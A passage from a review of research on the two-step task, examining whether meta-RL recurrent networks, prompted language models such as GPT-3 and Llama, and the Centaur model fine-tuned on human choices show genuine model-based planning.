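The agents' portrait resembled that of a Bayesian model with a single belief and differed from those of both model-based learners. For a given trial type and preference, though, the Bayesian model always makes the same change, whereas the agents' changes fell along several roughly parallel lines. Ji-An and colleagues call this a "history effect". Two histories that produce the same preference can leave different traces in an agent's memory, which slightly distort the next update.

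Earlier in training, the agents' representations differed substantially from every known cognitive model. Fitting standard models to a partly trained network can therefore be misleading, because one of them will always fit best even if none describes the network.

The agents also differed from animals on the same task, although both show the model-based signature. For several rats and mice, the small fitted networks showed that a reward after a rare transition moved the animal towards indifference between the two actions. An agent that infers which state is more likely to be rewarded would instead come to favour the other action if such rewards continued. Wang and Kurth-Nelson had found that networks and rats produce similar patterns in stay probabilities and lagged regressions. The phase portraits suggest that these measures are too coarse to show that networks and animals use the same strategy.

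### What a Bayesian match rules out

These portraits don't rule out that the agents plan. They are evidence against the model-based learners that Ji-An and colleagues fitted, which raise or lower a state's value by a fraction of the prediction error. But an agent that inferred the richer state by Bayes' rule and then looked ahead would have a portrait identical to the latent-state agent's.

Let p be the agent's probability that a is richer. The expected reward is 0.2 + 0.6p in a and 0.8 − 0.6p in b, a difference of 0.6 × (2p − 1). A planner weights these values by the transition probabilities, which multiplies the difference by another 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2):

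value of A − value of B = 0.36 × (2p − 1)

The latent-state model that Ji-An and colleagues fitted bases its choices on 2p − 1, the chance that a is richer minus the chance that b is. The planner's preference is 0.36 times that number. Fitting a model includes estimating an inverse temperature, a constant that multiplies the preference, so the two agents choose each action with exactly the same probability on every trial if the planner's inverse temperature is about 2.8 times as high.

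Wang and Kurth-Nelson's model-based reference learner was a planner of this kind, so their results are compatible with the later finding that the agents resemble a Bayesian model. The researchers used different names for what may be the same computation.

The argument that the networks don't look ahead thus rests on simplicity. When the transition probabilities are fixed, the planner's calculation reduces to multiplying by a constant, which training can store in the weights. This is a good reason to expect the networks to learn a fixed rule, but it isn't direct evidence that they do.

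### Agents that cannot learn within a task

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that a meta-RL agent's activity serves as a belief about which task it is playing. To test this, they trained ordinary agents alongside agents whose memory they erased after every attempt at a task. To make up for the lost memory, they told the second group after the first attempt which task they were in. If both groups performed equally well, knowing the task would be all that an ordinary agent needs to carry from one attempt to the next.

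In one experiment, the agents chose ten times between two options, one of which always gave a reward and the other never did. Both kinds of agent guessed on the first attempt and chose correctly from then on, earning 9.5 rewards on average. In another, the goal was at the left or right end of a corridor. Both kinds of agent searched for it on the first attempt and went straight to it on the second. The two kinds of agent also had similar learning curves.

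These results fit the proposal but barely test it. In both experiments, the first attempt reveals the task completely, so an agent never has to weigh uncertain evidence. An agent that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss would also average 9.5 rewards in the first experiment. Equal performance shows that knowing the task is enough to perform this well, but not how the ordinary agent stores that knowledge.

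Alver and Precup also suggest that Wang and colleagues' two-step network looked model-based because an agent needs a model of the transitions, observations and rewards to update its belief accurately. This is true in general, but not in the two-step task with fixed transitions, where the latent-state agent's update formulas don't include the transition probabilities. A network can therefore keep a perfectly accurate belief about the richer state without representing the transitions. Their argument would apply if the transitions differed from episode to episode.

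### From prediction errors to mechanisms

Wang and Kurth-Nelson's simulation of the monkey task showed that prediction errors can look model-based when there is nothing to plan, and research on mice provides a similar case. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* examines recurrent networks on a task in which mice received a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after smelling an odour. The mice made no choices that affected the outcome. In one version, 10% of trials had no reward, so the longer a mouse waited, the more likely it was that no reward was coming. A good prediction therefore depended on a belief about a hidden state. Earlier research had found dopamine prediction errors consistent with such a belief, and the recurrent networks also learned belief-like representations.

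An experiment on animals suggests that prediction errors may not cause the change in belief. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* reports that the animals inferred the hidden state of the reward probabilities from where they received rewards. The researchers then manipulated dopamine with light and concluded that it did not cause these updates, so a prediction error can reflect an inference that takes place elsewhere.

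The same researchers built a network model in which a recurrent network learns to predict observations and another part learns values and actions through reinforcement learning. The model reproduced their experimental data. Akam and colleagues hard-coded the latent-state agent's rule in their simulations, but in this model ordinary reinforcement learning finds the right action for each belief, and no part of the system has to look ahead.

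### What an intervention would add

Phase portraits and model fitting compare a network's outputs with a model's, while a translation between memory states shows only that the information is present. In a causal intervention, the experimenter would change the network's activity and record what happens next. This is much easier in an artificial network than in an animal, because the experimenter can set each unit to any value and replay the same trial with and without the change.

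To test the latent-state account, a researcher could find the direction in the network's activity that best tracks its belief about which state is richer, then shift the activity along this direction just before a choice until it corresponds to the opposite belief. If the network uses the belief, it should now favour the other action, and its predicted reward should be lower when it reaches the state that the original belief favoured. Its updates over the next few trials should also follow from the altered belief. A shift of the same size in a random direction should have a much smaller effect. If the choices stayed the same, the direction would carry information that the network doesn't act on, as happens in untrained networks.

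Such a result would show that the belief drives the choice, but not that the network looks ahead. To test for lookahead, a researcher would have to change the network's representation of where an action leads. A network trained with fixed transitions may have no such representation in its activity, since anything it has learned about them can be stored in its weights. A better candidate would be a network trained with many different transition probabilities, because it has to track the current ones during an episode.

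Even there, the researcher would need to find an intermediate step in which the network represents the state an action is likely to lead to before it chooses. Changing only that prediction should then change the choice. Changing the network's estimate of the transitions would not be enough, because a network with one learned rule for each arrangement would also change its choice. Failing to find the intermediate step would be weaker evidence, because the network might represent it in a form the researcher's method can't detect.

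### Transformers and other training methods

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can also learn within a task while their weights stay fixed. They can look back at earlier events directly, whereas an LSTM compresses the past into a single running memory state. A transformer could therefore recover the richer state from the record of past trials when it makes a choice.

Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on a family of planning tasks inspired by experiments with rodents. Its strategies fitted neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. The network stored intermediate results in its memory of earlier events and retrieved them when it had to decide. These were not two-step tasks, but the finding suggests that a network trained on the two-step task may also use neither of the strategies the task was designed to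 separate. If an agent does part of the calculation before the choice and the rest during it, there is no simple answer to whether it plans at decision time.

The training method also affects how an agent turns its belief into a choice. Meta-RL trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible, so the ideal agent always takes the action that is best given its belief. Many transformers instead learn by imitation. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) describes a transformer that learns to predict the best action in a task from a history of that task. In theory, such a network will choose each action with a probability equal to that action's chance of being the best, a strategy known as Thompson sampling or posterior sampling.

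On two-step task trials where both agents are 78.5% confident in b, an agent trained by imitation would choose B 78.5% of the time, while a reward-maximising agent would always choose B. The imitator would win about 56% of these trials and the maximiser about 60%. Both would show the model-based signature. Since they hold the same belief, the imitator's greater randomness would come from its training objective rather than from a poorer understanding of the task.

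Researchers can also train a network to predict what it will observe as well as to earn reward. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compares a standard recurrent agent with one that has extra prediction modules, which lengthen training by about 30 to 40%. The paper argues that prediction leads to representations closer to the optimal belief. That fits the untidy memories of the networks trained on reward alone, since training on reward favors good choices, whether or not the network represents its belief in a form that researchers can easily read.

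## Language models prompted to play the task

The recurrent networks learned the two-step task over thousands of episodes. A language model can play it without such training, because an experimenter can describe the task in words and let the model continue the text. In early results, language models also show signs of the model-based signature. But the experimenters named each first-stage option after the state it usually leads to, so a model could produce the signature just by choosing the option named after the state where it was last rewarded.

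### Turning the task into text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To use the model as a player, an experimenter writes a program that combines the instructions and a record of past trials in a single text, the prompt, which breaks off where the player has to choose. Here is an invented example:

> You are looking for pearls. Each day, you take a ferry to one of two islands and ask a diver there for a pearl. The divers' luck changes over time. Collect as many pearls as you can.
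>
> Two days ago, you took the ferry to North Island, landed on North Island, asked diver K, and got nothing.
>
> Yesterday, you took the ferry to North Island, landed on South Island, asked diver T, and got a pearl.
>
> Today, you take the ferry to

The model repeats yesterday's choice if its next word is "North" and switches if it is "South". Yesterday's trial had a rare transition and ended in a reward, so a model-free learner would favour North and a planner would favour South. The program then samples the island where the ferry lands, adds it to the text, and has the model choose between the two divers there in the same way. After the outcome, the program adds a line to the record and begins the next trial with the longer text.

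The language model's weights stay fixed throughout the task, and it adapts only through the growing text in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Networks trained by meta-RL also adapt with fixed weights, but their earlier training rewarded them for good choices in this same task. A language model has mostly been trained to predict the next token of existing text. The pearls that the instructions ask it to collect are only words in the prompt, and it receives no reward for collecting them.

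The experimenter also has to decide how to turn the model's probabilities into a choice. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most probable word. At a temperature of 1, it picks a word at random according to the model's probabilities.

### GPT-3's choices

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave the task to the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters that newer models have since replaced. In their cover story, the player takes a spaceship to planet X or Y and trades with one of two aliens there, who gives either treasure or junk. Each ship usually reaches the planet it is named after, with the same transition probabilities as in the 2011 task, and each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly. Binz and Schulz ran 200 games of 20 trials each at a temperature of 0.

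*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) later reused this method and printed the full prompt. The prompt includes the goal of collecting treasures and a warning that the aliens' chances of giving treasure change over time, but no transition probabilities. The model can infer these only from the ships' names and the record of past trips.

For this task, Binz and Schulz used chi-squared tests to compare how often GPT-3 repeated its first-stage choice after different kinds of trial. They report no regression coefficients. The sample sizes for the spaceship story, 1,984 and 1,816, add up to the 3,800 pairs of consecutive trials in 200 runs, so each test evidently compares common with rare transitions for one of the two outcomes. They also repeated the experiment with a story from Hare and Feher da Silva's research on people, about a musician who travels by magic carpet and performs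 for genies.

| Story | Last outcome | After a rare transition, GPT-3 repeated its choice | χ² | p | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceships | Treasure | Less often | 36.53 | < 0.001 | 15 points |
| Spaceships | Junk | More often | 5.17 | 0.023 | 6 points |
| Magic carpets | Gold coin | Less often | 20.30 | < 0.001 | 11 points |
| Magic carpets | No coin | More often | 1.08 | 0.30 | 3 points |

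The last column gives the largest difference in stay probability, in percentage points, that fits each statistic if 30% of transitions were rare. These effects are modest, since an agent that followed the reward-as-cue rule without error would show a difference of 100 points in every row. The p-values may be too small, because the tests treat all trials as independent although trials within a run share the same history.

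All four differences go in the direction that planning predicts, and Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 "relied on a deliberate model-based approach". The tests alone don't support a claim that strong, because a player who mixes model-based and model-free learning equally shows differences in the same directions. The tests can detect some model-based influence but can't rule out a model-free influence alongside it.

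In both stories, the transition mattered more after a win than after a loss. GPT-3 may have learned more from wins, a bias that Coda-Forno and colleagues found, using a different task, in almost all of the well-known models they examined. Or it may have tended to name the planet where it had just found treasure, without an equally strong tendency to avoid a planet where it had found junk. The change of story may have made no difference. The effect after a loss was significant in one story and not in the other, but the gaps of 6 and 3 points are close enough that the difference could be chance.

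Other results in the same research give reason to doubt that GPT-3 was deliberating. In the preprint *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), Binz and Schulz note that their conclusion is at odds with GPT-3's performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where it gave the tempting wrong answer to all three puzzles. GPT-3 also did badly when it had to use a causal structure given in the prompt. It made the same predictions whether substance A caused substance B or B caused A, although the correct predictions differ when someone adds B by hand.

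### Comparing 35 models

CogBench is a set of seven text-based psychology experiments, including the two-step task. Coda-Forno and colleagues ran it on 35 models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Llama 2. Each model played 100 games of 20 trials by default, at temperature 0. The researchers measured "model-basedness" as the interaction coefficient in a regression of stay probabilities, scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and the average person scores 1.

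GPT-4 scored well above 1, but it may not have planned more than people do, because the size of the interaction also depends on how consistently a player chooses. In the worked trial from earlier, a player picks A, reaches b through a rare transition and wins. If the player's mixing weight is 0.7, the model-free part favours A by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and the planning part favours B by 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105. B leads by only 0.03, so a player with the inverse temperature of 5 used there would still stay with A 46% of the time. A player that always takes the better option would switch every time, as would a pure planner that chooses without noise. Setting a language model's temperature to 0 similarly hides how close the decision was, so a slight preference for the planner's choice counts as much as a strong one. An experimenter could avoid this by recording the probabilities of the two words instead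 of the choice, which is a much finer measurement than any human player provides.

In a regression across the 35 models, those with more parameters scored higher (coefficient 0.481, p < 0.001), while the amount of training data and the use of code in training had no significant effect. But all six models with more than 70 billion parameters were proprietary, and the researchers had to rely on the best information they could get about proprietary models. Also, 24 of the 35 models were versions or descendants of Llama 2. The regression adjusts for these relationships, but the 24 models still provide less evidence than 24 independent ones would.

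Coda-Forno and colleagues note that a planner and a model-free learner earn the same reward on average in this version of the task. They nevertheless suggest that good performance can indicate model-based behaviour, since the proprietary models that could solve the task were at least as model-based as people. If the models with a stronger model-based signature found more treasure, planning at the first stage is unlikely to be the reason. More likely, a model that makes good use of the record does better at both stages, including the choice between aliens, which involves no planning.

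Many developers train their models further on human judgements of which answers are better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The average distance from human behaviour across CogBench's ten behavioural measures was 11.7% smaller for models with this training. Those measures also cover risk-taking, patience and exploration, so the result doesn't establish that human feedback makes a model play the two-step task more like a planner.

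Coda-Forno and colleagues added an instruction to the prompts of five models to take a step back, identify the concepts and principles relevant to the question, and reason from those. This raised the model-basedness score by 118.59% on average. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the models to break the problem into smaller steps, raised it by 64.59%. In a task about judging probabilities, chain-of-thought prompting produced the larger gain, 9.01% compared with 3.10% for stepping back. The researchers think that stepping back helps a model represent the abstract structure of the problem, though they call the analysis an initial observation. Since an instruction that isn't specific to the task can double the score, the score describes a model together with its prompt, and a model may not have a single level of model-basedness.

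### What the prompt gives away

The CogBench prompt calls the option that usually leads to planet X the spaceship to planet X, so a language model has information about where each option usually leads before the first trial. The Tibetan characters used in the 2011 experiment did not indicate which state they usually led to.

The names also make the reward-as-cue strategy very easy. After a treasure, the model repeats the name of the planet where it found the treasure, and after junk it gives the other name, so it needs only the last line of the record. A recurrent network has to learn through long training that a reward in b should be followed by B, but here the action and the state share a name, and text predictors readily copy names from earlier in the text.

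A model that takes the ship to X in order to get to X is arguably planning, if only by one step, but its choices look the same as those of a model that copies the planet's name from beside the word "treasures". Neutral names, such as ship F and ship J, would make copying useless, because the model would have to work out from the record where each ship usually goes. This wouldn't take long, since if the player knows that the two ships favour opposite planets, the majority of the first five trips indicates the right arrangement 84% of the time. A stricter version would mislabel the ships, so that the ship to X usually lands on Y. A model that went by the names would then show the signature of model-based control in reverse, while one that used the record would soon correct for the labels.

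The record in the prompt also reduces how much a model has to remember. A person or a recurrent network has to remember which planet a ship reached and what happened there, but the prompt keeps every trip in view, word for word. It therefore supplies much of the memory that *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* requires of any player. A high score doesn't measure how well a model would do if it had to keep track of the game by itself. The comparison with people is also uneven, since holding the pieces in mind is part of what makes planning hard for them.

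### Twenty trials at a time

A game of 20 trials contains only about six rare transitions, and about half of them end in a reward. These rewarded rare transitions are the most informative trials, and with only about three of them, one game reveals little about the player. Researchers can pool games because the same model weights produce all of them, and 200 games give 4,000 trials, far more than one person plays. The pooled data are enough to estimate average stay probabilities, but they are less useful for studying how a preference builds up over many trials, since each game starts afresh and lasts only 20 trials.

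The reward probabilities also have little time to change. If they drift as slowly as in the 2011 task, they typically change by about 0.11 over a whole game. A player could settle on one good alien early and do well without tracking anything, so the short game hardly tests the continual updating that the drift was meant to require.

Short games do have the advantage of limiting what a model can learn during play. Akam and colleagues argued that a player needs to see several reversals to discover the latent-state strategy through experience, and 20 trials with slow drift don't offer that. If a language model uses either this strategy or the reward-as-cue rule, it must have learned it in training or taken it from the names in the prompt.

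### A published task in the training data

GPT-3's answers to well-known puzzles changed when Binz and Schulz changed the wording. In one puzzle, the player sees four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7 and must choose which to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 gave the accepted answer, A and 7, but chose A and K when the cards were listed as 4, 7, A and K. This suggests that the standard version was in its training data and that it had not worked out the answer.

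They consider their two-step results safe from this problem because a program generates the prompts, and each game has a new sequence of trips and treasures. A model therefore can't rely on a memorised list of choices, but it could still rely on a memorised description of the task. The two-step task is one of the best-known experiments in its field, and many papers explain which choices count as model-based. The carpet story comes from a published experiment, and versions for human participants with spaceships and aliens are also common. A model could recognise the set-up and continue the text as those papers suggest, or it could reproduce the average behaviour of human participants. Either would produce the signature of model-based control without the model predicting where a ship will land.

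GPT-3's choices alone are not enough to determine whether this happened. Changing the cover story is a weak check, since the structure of two options, two places and occasional detours stays recognisable. A better check would change the structure, for example by adding a third planet or reversing the transition probabilities partway through a game, so that the published description no longer supplied the right choice. The problem also grows over time, because each new paper about language models on the two-step task adds to the text that developers may use to train later models.

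### Prediction errors inside Llama

Researchers can examine an open model's internal workings as well as its choices. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama 3 70B while it played a simplified two-step task. Going left led to an apple state and going right to an orange state, where a second choice between left and right brought a reward. Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds so that it saw the options. It earned clearly more than chance and often found the best path, while the version with 8 billion parameters stayed roughly at chance.

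The researchers wanted to know whether Llama computes prediction errors. In a task with several steps, the error has to include the value of the state the player has reached:

δ = r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Here Q(s,a) is the value of the action just taken, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The first choice in this task never brings an immediate reward, so its error comes entirely from the difference between the value of the new state and the value the player expected.

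Llama has 80 layers and passes a list of 8,192 numbers from each layer to the next. Each number usually helps represent many different things, so Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer. This small network rebuilds the list from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They also recorded Llama on two variants of the task, in which the rewards or the transitions changed halfway through, and then compared the features with the prediction errors of a Q-learning model fitted to Llama's choices.

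The best match was a feature in block 34, whose correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error accounts for about a third of the variation. Its activation rose sharply when Llama received an unexpected reward or arrived in an unexpected state. To test whether the feature affected Llama's choices, the researchers set it to zero before each one. Llama then earned significantly less, and its choices looked less like those of a Q-learner. Suppressing the feature in the same block with the lowest correlation did not make the choices fit Q-learning any worse. Forcing the first feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the representations of values and prediction errors in later blocks.

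This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because it shows that Llama's choices depend on the feature. But the control feature, which is unrelated to prediction errors, may also hardly matter in this task. Suppressing it would then change little, whatever the prediction-error feature does. A control feature that was as active during the game as the prediction-error feature would be more convincing.

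The result is not evidence for or against planning in Llama. The transitions in the main task were deterministic, so there were no rare transitions to distinguish a planner from a model-free learner. The Q-learning model fit the choices better than a model that valued only immediate rewards and one that only repeated earlier choices. But a planner would also value later rewards, and no planner was fitted for comparison. Prediction errors can accompany either model-based or model-free choice, as seen in the recurrent networks.

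Another of their experiments tested more directly what Llama learns about transitions. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 named points, without any rewards, and predicted the next point. Its features matched the successor representation, a table of how often each point is likely to follow in the future, better than they matched a table of transition probabilities (highest correlations of 0.62 and 0.49). An agent can learn the successor representation through prediction errors, much as a model-free learner learns values. In the two-step task, such an agent could multiply its stored expectation of reaching each state by that state's current value and add up the results, which is the same sum a planner calculates. A language model that did this would show the full signature, and it would be using stored predictions about where its actions lead. Demircan and colleagues did not test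 this on a task with rare transitions.

### Does writing before choosing count as planning?

Developers now train many language models to write out their reasoning before they answer, but none of the experiments above tested such a model. GPT-3 and most of the CogBench models gave their choice directly. Older models received step-back prompts to write out their reasoning, but they had no special training to do so. These results therefore don't show how the models of 2025 and 2026 would play the two-step task.

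Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, start from a puzzle. Writing a thought earns no reward and changes nothing in the outside world, so it is not obvious why model-free training would favour it. They add two things to the standard description of an agent: a thought state τ, which for a language model is the text it has written for itself, and thought actions, which change only τ. The agent's behaviour depends on both the outside state s and the thought state. In their analysis, a step of training replaces an ordinary action with a thought action only if

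γ·v(s,τ′) > q(s,τ,a) for every ordinary action a

where v(s,τ′) is the reward the agent can expect once it has had the thought, q(s,τ,a) is what it can expect if it acts at once, and γ is the discount for the step it loses. For instance, suppose an agent wins 50% of the time if it chooses immediately and 60% if it writes a note first. With a discount of 0.9, the note is worth 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, so training favours writing it. If the immediate choice later improves to 55%, the note no longer pays. Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal agent in their model never thinks at all, because it would do just as well by acting on the conclusion straight away.

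Thinking thus helps only if the agent already behaves better in some thought states than in others. They demonstrate this in a small grid by first training a network to walk to one corner after the symbol A and to the opposite corner after the symbol B. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. The network learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B, and walk to the second, and it learned this much faster than a copy that couldn't output the symbols. The symbols are thoughts in the theory's sense, but they only trigger skills the network already had and don't predict anything.

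They also tested 11 language models on sums of five four-digit numbers. Including the running totals in the prompt raised every model's accuracy, for example from about 5% to 96% in one version of Qwen2.5. The experimenters supplied correct totals, so the models had only one addition left to do. The test shows that useful text in the prompt improves answers, as the theory requires, but not that the models would have produced that text themselves.

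On this account, thinking improves the choice in the current situation, as planning does, but it doesn't require forward prediction or search. Reward can therefore train a model to write useful thoughts that are not plans. Such training may still produce planning. Hanna and Corrado cite work by Bush and colleagues, who found that a network trained by model-free reinforcement learning had learned to propose and evaluate sequences of future actions internally.

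Whether a written thought is a plan depends on what it contains and on what the model does with it. In the pearl game, a model might follow the reward-as-cue rule and write that South Island gave a pearl yesterday, so it will go south. Or it might write that going south offers the better chance because the ferry to South Island usually lands there and a diver there has been lucky. Only the second note includes a prediction of where the action leads. Reward in the original two-step task would hardly teach a model to prefer the second note, because good first-stage choices earn almost no extra reward in that task.

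A model could also write a forward-looking note without using it to make its choice. An experimenter can check this by editing the note. If the note now says that the ferry to South Island usually lands on North Island, and the rest stays the same, a model that relies on the prediction should go north. The experimenter can edit the prediction directly because it is written in the note, whereas in a recurrent network they would first have to find the predicted state in the network's activity. The test also needs a comparison with edits to irrelevant parts of the note, because a language model may react to any odd sentence in its prompt. If changing the prediction doesn't change the choice, the model didn't use the written prediction, but it may still have made another prediction without writing it down.

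## Language models fine-tuned on human choices

Researchers can train a language model to predict what a person playing the two-step task will choose next, instead of prompting the model to play the task itself. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments. Centaur predicts two-step choices better than the standard model, which combines model-based and model-free learning. But people's choices contain the signature of model-based control, so a model that predicts them well will reproduce that signature whether or not it plans.

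### Predicting choices and earning reward

Meta-RL adjusts a network's weights so that its choices earn more reward, whereas imitation adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the choices a person made. The person's winnings appear in the text the model reads, but the model is not trained to increase them.

The training penalty for each choice is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to that choice. If people in a certain situation stay with probability p and the model predicts that they stay with probability q, the average penalty is

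−[p·ln q + (1 − p)·ln(1 − q)]

The average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability q equals the player's actual probability p. The mixed player from the earlier worked trial stayed 56% of the time after a rewarded rare transition. Predicting a 0.56 probability of staying gives an average penalty of 0.69, while predicting 0.95 gives 1.35. Training therefore teaches the imitator to assign staying a probability of 0.56, even though switching offered the better chance of a reward.

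A very simple program can imitate people well enough to show the signature. Suppose a researcher records how often people stay after each of the four kinds of trial, and a program stays or switches at random with those probabilities. It will show the same average signature as the people, although it contains no values for the options and no information about where they lead. It would predict individuals poorly, because it uses only the last trial and treats everyone alike. A program that predicts individuals better has to use more of the trial history, but the signature alone doesn't show that it does.

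### Centaur's training

Binz and colleagues started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta. They built a dataset called Psych-101 by transcribing 160 experiments into plain English. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. Each transcript covers one person's complete session, including the instructions, what the person saw, each response and the feedback.

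They left Llama's own weights unchanged and added small trainable parts called low-rank adapters. If a layer of Llama turns an input X into XW, the adapted layer produces

Y = XW + α·X·L₁·L₂

Here L₁ and L₂ are thin matrices that training adjusts, and α scales their contribution. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W contains about 67 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together contain about 131,000. The adapters increased the model's total number of parameters by 0.15%. Training took one pass through the data and about five days on a single graphics processor.

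Binz and colleagues penalized Centaur only for errors in predicting the human responses, and not for errors in predicting the rest of the transcript, including which planet a spaceship reached and whether it found treasure there. Fine-tuning therefore never directly trained Centaur to predict transitions, and neither did the meta-RL algorithm with the recurrent networks. Centaur could still learn to use the transitions if this helped it predict people's responses.

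The supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* lists three sources of two-step data, totaling 687 people and 175,780 choices, less than 2% of Psych-101. All three use a story about spaceships and planets. Two include a version in which each ship always flies to the same planet. In the third, with 139 people, the ships sometimes go to the other planet. The ships are named with arbitrary letters, so Centaur could not simply repeat a planet's name, a shortcut that the CogBench prompts allowed.

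### Fit to new people and a new story

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), gives the scores for each task. The table below also converts each average penalty into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the person's actual choice.

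| | New people, spaceship story | New people, magic-carpet story |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 (50%) | 0.69 (50%) |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.61 (54%) | 0.63 (53%) |
| Hybrid of model-based and model-free learning | 0.60 (55%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Centaur | 0.50 (61%) | 0.51 (60%) |

Centaur improves on guessing by more than twice as much as the hybrid does on new people with the spaceship story. But the hybrid was at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for everyone, including a single mixing weight, although people differ widely in how much they appear to plan. Centaur reads each person's earlier choices and can adapt its predictions to that person. A fairer comparison would have fitted the hybrid to each person's early trials and tested it on the later ones. Llama almost matched the hybrid without fine-tuning on human choices, which also suggests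 that this version of the hybrid is not a demanding baseline.

The score is also a weak measure of planning because it averages over all choices. In the versions with a second choice, about half of the choices are between two aliens on the same planet, which needs no planning. Centaur could gain much of its advantage on these choices, for example by predicting better when people return to the same alien, since the hybrid's term for repeating choices covered only the first stage.

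The magic-carpet data contain 9,702 choices made by 24 people in Hare and Feher da Silva's research. Psych-101 contains no experiments with this story, so Centaur's good score shows that its predictions don't depend on words such as "spaceship" and "planet". But the task had the same structure as before, and the instructions stated which mountain each carpet usually flew to.

For this test, Binz and colleagues took the hybrid's parameters from a spaceship experiment. In the earlier human studies, players given the carpet story had much higher mixing weights than players of the original task. The hybrid may therefore have had the wrong mixing weight for the carpet players, whereas Centaur could infer from the record that a person was responding to transitions. The result is good evidence that Centaur transfers what it has learned to a new story, but weaker evidence that the hybrid misdescribes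 these players.

### Simulated players

Centaur can also play the task by itself if a program samples choices from its predictions and adds them to the record. Binz and colleagues ran many such simulations and estimated how model-based each run was. Some runs looked purely model-free, some purely model-based, and others mixed. The estimates formed two clusters, as they did for people.

All of these runs came from the same weights, but there is a plausible explanation for their variety in the supplement to the 2024 paper. Binz and colleagues argue there that Centaur has to infer what kind of person produced the record in order to predict that person well. When Centaur plays by itself, the record consists of its own earlier choices.

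A simple case shows how this could produce different types of player. Suppose half of the people in the training data are model-free and half are planners, with the stay probabilities from the earlier worked trial. After a rewarded rare transition, a model-free player stays with probability 0.78 and a planner with probability 0.32. In a new game, the best prediction is the average of 0.55. If the program happens to sample "stay", the probability that the record belongs to a model-free player rises from 0.5 to

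0.78 / (0.78 + 0.32) = 0.71

The next time the same situation arises, the predicted probability of staying is 0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.32 = 0.65. If the program samples "switch" instead, the record looks more like a planner's, and the predicted probability falls to 0.43. Over a long game, an ideal imitator would settle into one type, and across many games it would produce each type as often as it occurs among people. A run may therefore look purely model-based only because its early choices resembled a planner's.

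Some of the spread may also come from estimation noise, since players with the same true mixing weight would still get different fitted weights.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on CogBench. Fine-tuning brought its model-basedness closer to the human value, and the statistical evidence for this change (z = 9.6) was far stronger than for a change in any of the other nine behavioural measures (the next strongest was z = 2.6). Its reward on the two-step task did not improve significantly (p = 0.07). This fits the difference between the two kinds of training, since imitation can change the model-based signature considerably without making the model better at earning reward.

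### Brain recordings during the task

Binz and colleagues then compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people who had each made about 300 choices in the task. They had played with either the carpet story or an abstract description, neither of which appeared in the training data. The researchers recorded Centaur's activity before each choice and after each outcome. For every person and brain region, they fitted a linear regression on two blocks of scans to predict brain activity from Centaur's activity, then tested it on a third block.

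Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's at every layer the researchers compared. Quantities from a conventional cognitive model predicted them much less accurately, but the researchers note that the analysis was possible only because the language model's representations are so expressive. A regression can find many more useful patterns in a large network's activity than in a handful of learned values, so the cognitive model's worse predictions don't show that it describes the wrong process.

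The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand that participants used to press the keys. Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur's ability to predict choices may explain this result. Any system whose activity indicates which key a person is about to press should help predict activity in this region, however the system predicts the key press.

Centaur also predicted activity in the accumbens better than Llama did. The accumbens is a part of the ventral striatum where earlier research had found prediction errors, so this result is closer to the computation that the two-step task was designed to study. But model activity that only reflects whether the last outcome was surprising could also predict a response to reward. The evidence for a shared mechanism would be stronger if the match remained after accounting for the choices, states and outcomes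 that both the person and the model had encountered.

### How much of the prompt Centaur uses

Centaur might predict choices well without using much of the information in its prompts. Researchers tested this by removing crucial task information from the prompts in three ways. Centaur still generally predicted people's choices better than the specialised cognitive models. This overall result doesn't settle what Centaur uses in the two-step task, where a shortened record can still contain a lot of information.

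*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) helps make the question more precise by dividing a prompt into the instructions, the stimuli, the feedback and the person's earlier choices. In the most extreme case, the earlier choices alone might predict the next choice as well as the whole prompt does. In a less extreme case, the model might use the regular layout of the record to find the choice but ignore what the statements in it mean.

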